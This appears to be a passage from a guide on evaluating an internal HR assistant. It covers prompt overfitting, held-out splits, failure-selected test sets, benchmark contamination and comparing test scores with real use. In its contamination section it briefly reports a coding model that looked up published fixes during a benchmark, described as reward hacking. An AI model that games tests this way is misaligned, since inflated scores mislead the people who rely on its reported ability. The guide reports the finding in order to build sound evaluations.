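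Automatic tuning has the same problem. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for up to three rounds, using one group of questions to choose the best version and another to test it. Over 17 runs, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the questions used for choosing and 5.2 points on the test questions. On a legal test with only 25 questions for choosing, one model gained 20 points on those questions but only 2 on the test questions, or one more correct answer out of 49. When they deliberately gave GPT-5 the test questions as feedback, the score was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% without them.

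A small set can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether claims had support each got 16 of 24 questions right, but their scores differed by 8.3 points on 120 new questions.

### How to split 120 items

The remedy is to keep some items out of sight while the team adjusts the assistant, and to use them only for a final measurement. These are called held-out items. Measuring accuracy takes more items than finding faults, so most of the 120 should be held out:

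| Stratum | For adjusting the assistant | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Typical questions | 20 | 50 |
| Edge cases | 10 | 10 |
| Unanswerable questions | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 80 |

Scoring only the held-out items loses little precision. A score of 90% has an interval from 82% to 95% on all 90 answerable items, and from 80% to 95% on the 60 held-out ones. The split should be random within each stratum, but related questions have to stay together. If the question about day 90 is in the first group and the one about day 91 is held out, adjusting the prompt to fix the first will probably also fix the second.

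If the company compares Models A and B only once and adjusts nothing, it can use all 120 items. The winner's score will still be slightly too high, but choosing between two candidates inflates it much less than choosing among 20.

Held-out items lose their value when a team keeps reusing them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 attributes each and labelled them at random, so that no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half the examples to build a predictor and held out the other half. They then kept the 500 attributes that seemed most useful in the first half and also showed the same pattern in the held-out half. The predictor scored over 63% on the 10,000 held-out examples but about 50% on new ones, because the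 held-out examples had influenced the choice of attributes.

Their solution, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a result from the development data.
2. The program compares it with the result on the held-out data, adding a little random noise to the comparison.
3. If the two are close, it confirms only that, without revealing the held-out result.
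4. If they are far apart, it gives the held-out result with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed allowance of such answers.

The analyst learns so little each time that the held-out data stays usable for many more questions. But the method needs far more data than a small team has. The formula in the proof requires more than four million examples to guarantee that 20 answers are all within five points of the truth. The experiment worked with 10,000 held-out examples, which is still far more than 80.

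The company can still borrow the idea of revealing very little by having one colleague keep the 80 items and tell the others only whether a new version has passed a preset limit. Once the team reads the individual failures, it should move those items to the regression tests and replace them with new questions from the log.

Zhang and colleagues suggest another approach for a team that has already narrowed its search to a short list of prompts. The team takes items that played no part in the search and splits them at random many times. In each split, it uses one part to set how much weight each prompt gets and the other to calculate the score. The average score over all the splits estimates how well this way of choosing would work on new questions.

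### Items chosen because a model failed them

Imagine that Model A answers 1,000 questions from the log. It always gets 850 right and 50 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 100 right, so its true accuracy is 90%. On one run it gets about 100 questions wrong, and someone turns those into a test.

Model A has scored zero on this test because the test contains only questions it failed. If the team runs it again unchanged, it will get about 25 right, because it had an even chance on half of those questions. If the team had edited the prompt between runs, it would probably credit the edit for the improvement. Another model with the same 90% accuracy, whose mistakes fell on unrelated questions, would score about 90%.

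The rise from zero to 25 is an example of regression to the mean, in which an unusually low result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found this pattern when comparing versions of the Llama and Qwen models question by question. Accuracy mostly rose on questions where it had been low and fell on those where it had been high. Regression didn't explain all of the changes, since one model family became less accurate in physics and the other in law.

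To measure an edit fairly, the team should therefore run the old and new prompts several times each on the same items. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites a study in which comparing single runs missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed, and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged ones as changed.

Makers of public benchmarks often use models to remove easy questions, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four tests using 18 different models in turn. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The ranking also depended on which model did the filtering, and models built on the same base as the filter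 did especially badly. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed, where the reference answers are most doubtful.

Filtering questions with several models reduces the disadvantage for each one. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) examines the common rule of keeping a question only if fewer than half of a panel of models can answer it. A model's own result matters only when the rest of the panel is evenly balanced. In those cases, a question is kept if the model fails it and removed if the model answers it correctly, so being on the panel can never raise the model's score. On a programming benchmark, being on the panel lowered a model's score by about four points when the panel had eight models, but by only 0.4 points when it had 96.

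Li then scored the models on the same programming tasks with the instructions in a different format. About a third of the penalty remained, reflecting tasks that really were harder for the models. The rest came from chance or from the original format. A set built from Model A's failures would probably contain a similar mixture of real weaknesses and bad luck.

The company can still collect Model A's failures to look for faults, but it should compare the models on questions that someone chose without seeing either model's responses.

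### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train models on text from the web, which often includes published tests and their answers. A model can then repeat an answer it has memorised, a problem researchers call contamination.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early measurement, GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match those in GSM8K. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new ones were no harder. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and models more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, a small model that lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

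Evidence from November 2026 shows that some models have seen much more of the tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test with their answers, and copied a spelling mistake from the original. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K.

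When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counted every question a model reproduced as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE's lower score is too harsh, because the model might have solved many of those questions without having seen them. So ERNIE's lead can't be trusted, but ERNIE isn't necessarily the weakest model.

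Finished assistants also do worse when familiar tasks change slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two of them on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, and then on the same tasks with small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch to limit contamination, so writing new tasks may not prevent contamination for long after they are published. But part of the drop in success rates may be because the changes made some tasks harder.

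Output containing information that a model could not have worked out is a more direct sign of exposure. On nine of 63 tasks in another benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that were in the hidden grading tests but not in its instructions. The previous version did so on one task. Agreement with wrong reference answers is suspicious for the same reason. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model that scores other models' responses, agreed with faulty references 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Contamination could explain this, but so could heavy tuning towards those benchmarks.

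A model that can search the web may find a test's answers online without having memorised them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that run many searches before answering. On 60 of 100 questions sampled from a medical exam, Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and its answer. Wang and colleagues estimate that finding such pages raised scores by up to 4%. The effect on some programming tests seems to be much larger. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study from the programming-tool company Cursor, reports that Opus 4.8 Max looked up the published fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. Scores fell sharply when Cursor blocked the sources of those fixes.

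### How far do private questions help?

A company that writes its own questions and never publishes them avoids most of this problem. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a test whose makers had kept the questions, answers and source reports off the web until they released it. It also compared models with different training cut-off dates, because a model trained on more recent text is more likely to have seen a leaked question.

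Private questions can still leak in two ways. The first is through the model's provider, since the company has to send it every question in order to run the test. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They believed that providers don't usually train on such data, but they kept a few problems back in case. The company should check whether its contract forbids training on its data, and keep the reference answers out of anything it sends. (An LLM judge needs those answers, so the same contract terms should cover the judge.)

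The second is through the company's own files. If someone saves the spreadsheet of questions and answers in a folder the assistant searches, it may find the answers there instead of in the handbook. The team should keep the set somewhere the assistant can't reach, and check which passages it retrieved during the test.

If the handbook is on a public website, the model may have been trained on it, perhaps on an old edition. The company can check by asking the questions without the supplied passages. If the model still answers "five days, by 31 March", its training data may have included the handbook, although the answer could also come from what other employers commonly do. Training on the handbook matters most for unanswerable items made by deleting a fact from the passage, because the model may have learned the missing fact.

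### Blind spots and old questions

If three HR officers write all the edge cases, the set will reflect what they know and how they write. They may think of parental leave and transfers but never of someone who paid for a hotel with a personal loyalty card. They will probably write "carry over", while some staff write "roll over my holidays". Adding more of their questions narrows the confidence interval but doesn't fill these gaps.

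A written list of what to test, like the one in CheckList, helps with this, and so do suggestions from people in other departments. To estimate how much is missing, the company can draw 50 random questions from the log and, for each one, look for an item in the set that tests the same rule. If ten of the 50 have no such item, the set probably misses between 11% and 33% of what staff ask.

The match between the set and the questions staff ask also gets worse with time. When the company opens an office abroad, staff start asking about foreign tax and exchange rates. Once they trust the assistant, they may ask it harder questions. In the invented results, if edge cases grew from 5% to 15% of answerable questions, Model A's estimated accuracy would fall from 93.3% to 91.4% without any change in the model. Reference answers also go out of date when rules change.

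The model may change too, because providers update the models they host. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study of toxicity detection in which 10.9% of individual predictions got worse after such updates. Some previously correct predictions became wrong in 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved.

Correcting an old set also means that scores from before and after the correction aren't comparable. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) ran GPT-4 on the old and corrected versions of a test of office tasks. The model scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. The corrections had changed the wording or reference answer of only 8% of the tasks, and looser grading rules affected some others. The company should therefore give each version of its set a number and date, and rerun at least one older model whenever it changes the set. It could review the set every three months and replace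 about a tenth of the questions with recent ones from the log.

### Comparing the score with real use

These problems can occur together, and the best way to measure their effect is to compare the test score with results in actual use. Kucia and Gawlik made a similar comparison in Warsaw, where one search method's score fell from 90% on questions written by a model to 53% on students' own questions.

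Programmers' reviews of AI-written code show a similar gap. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bugs from open-source software and uses automated tests to check its fixes. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of such software to review fixes that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected many of them. METR concludes that a simple reading of the score can make models seem more useful than they are. It doesn't conclude that the models are unable to write acceptable code, since human feedback might have improved the fixes.

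Three months after launch, the handbook company can make its own comparison by having a person grade the assistant's responses to 200 random answerable questions from the log. Suppose the accuracy predicted from the set was 93.3%, but only 170 of the 200 responses are correct. That is 85%, with an interval from 79% to 89%, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The company can then sort the 30 failures by cause. If the search step missed the right page in 15 of them, the set was easier than the real job because it always supplied the correct passage. If most of the 30 failures concern a policy that began after launch, the set is out of date.

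### Is a flawed set better than no set?

Even with these flaws, a written set is easier to correct than an opinion a manager forms by trying the assistant for an afternoon. The manager also chooses the questions, probably remembers the most striking answers, and may try several versions before settling on one, but leaves no record to check. With a written set, a colleague can see which questions were missing, regrade a response or run the whole test again.

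There is a better objection, which is that people trust numbers more than opinions. A manager who merely likes the assistant might still have HR check its answers, whereas a score of 95% might persuade the same manager to stop the checks. So the company should decide which claims its evidence can support before it acts on the score. Assuming that the reference answers are correct:

| Flaw | What the company can't conclude | What it still can |
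|---|---|---|
| The team chose the best of many prompts on these items | That the winning score is the assistant's accuracy | That the winning prompt still fails certain questions |
| Someone chose the items because Model A failed them | How often A fails, or that Model B is better | That A has a fault, if it fails the same question repeatedly |
| The model may have seen the answers | That a correct answer shows ability | That a wrong answer shows a fault |
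| A few people wrote all the questions | How accurate the assistant is on everything staff ask | How it handles the rules that the set covers |
| The set is a year old | How accurate the assistant is today | That it fails certain questions about rules that haven't changed, if it fails them again now |

Low scores often remain informative despite these flaws, because tuning on the items and prior exposure to the answers both tend to raise a score. If the best of 20 prompts gets only 70% on typical questions that the model may already have seen, the assistant's true accuracy is probably even lower, and the company doesn't need a better test to decide against launching it.
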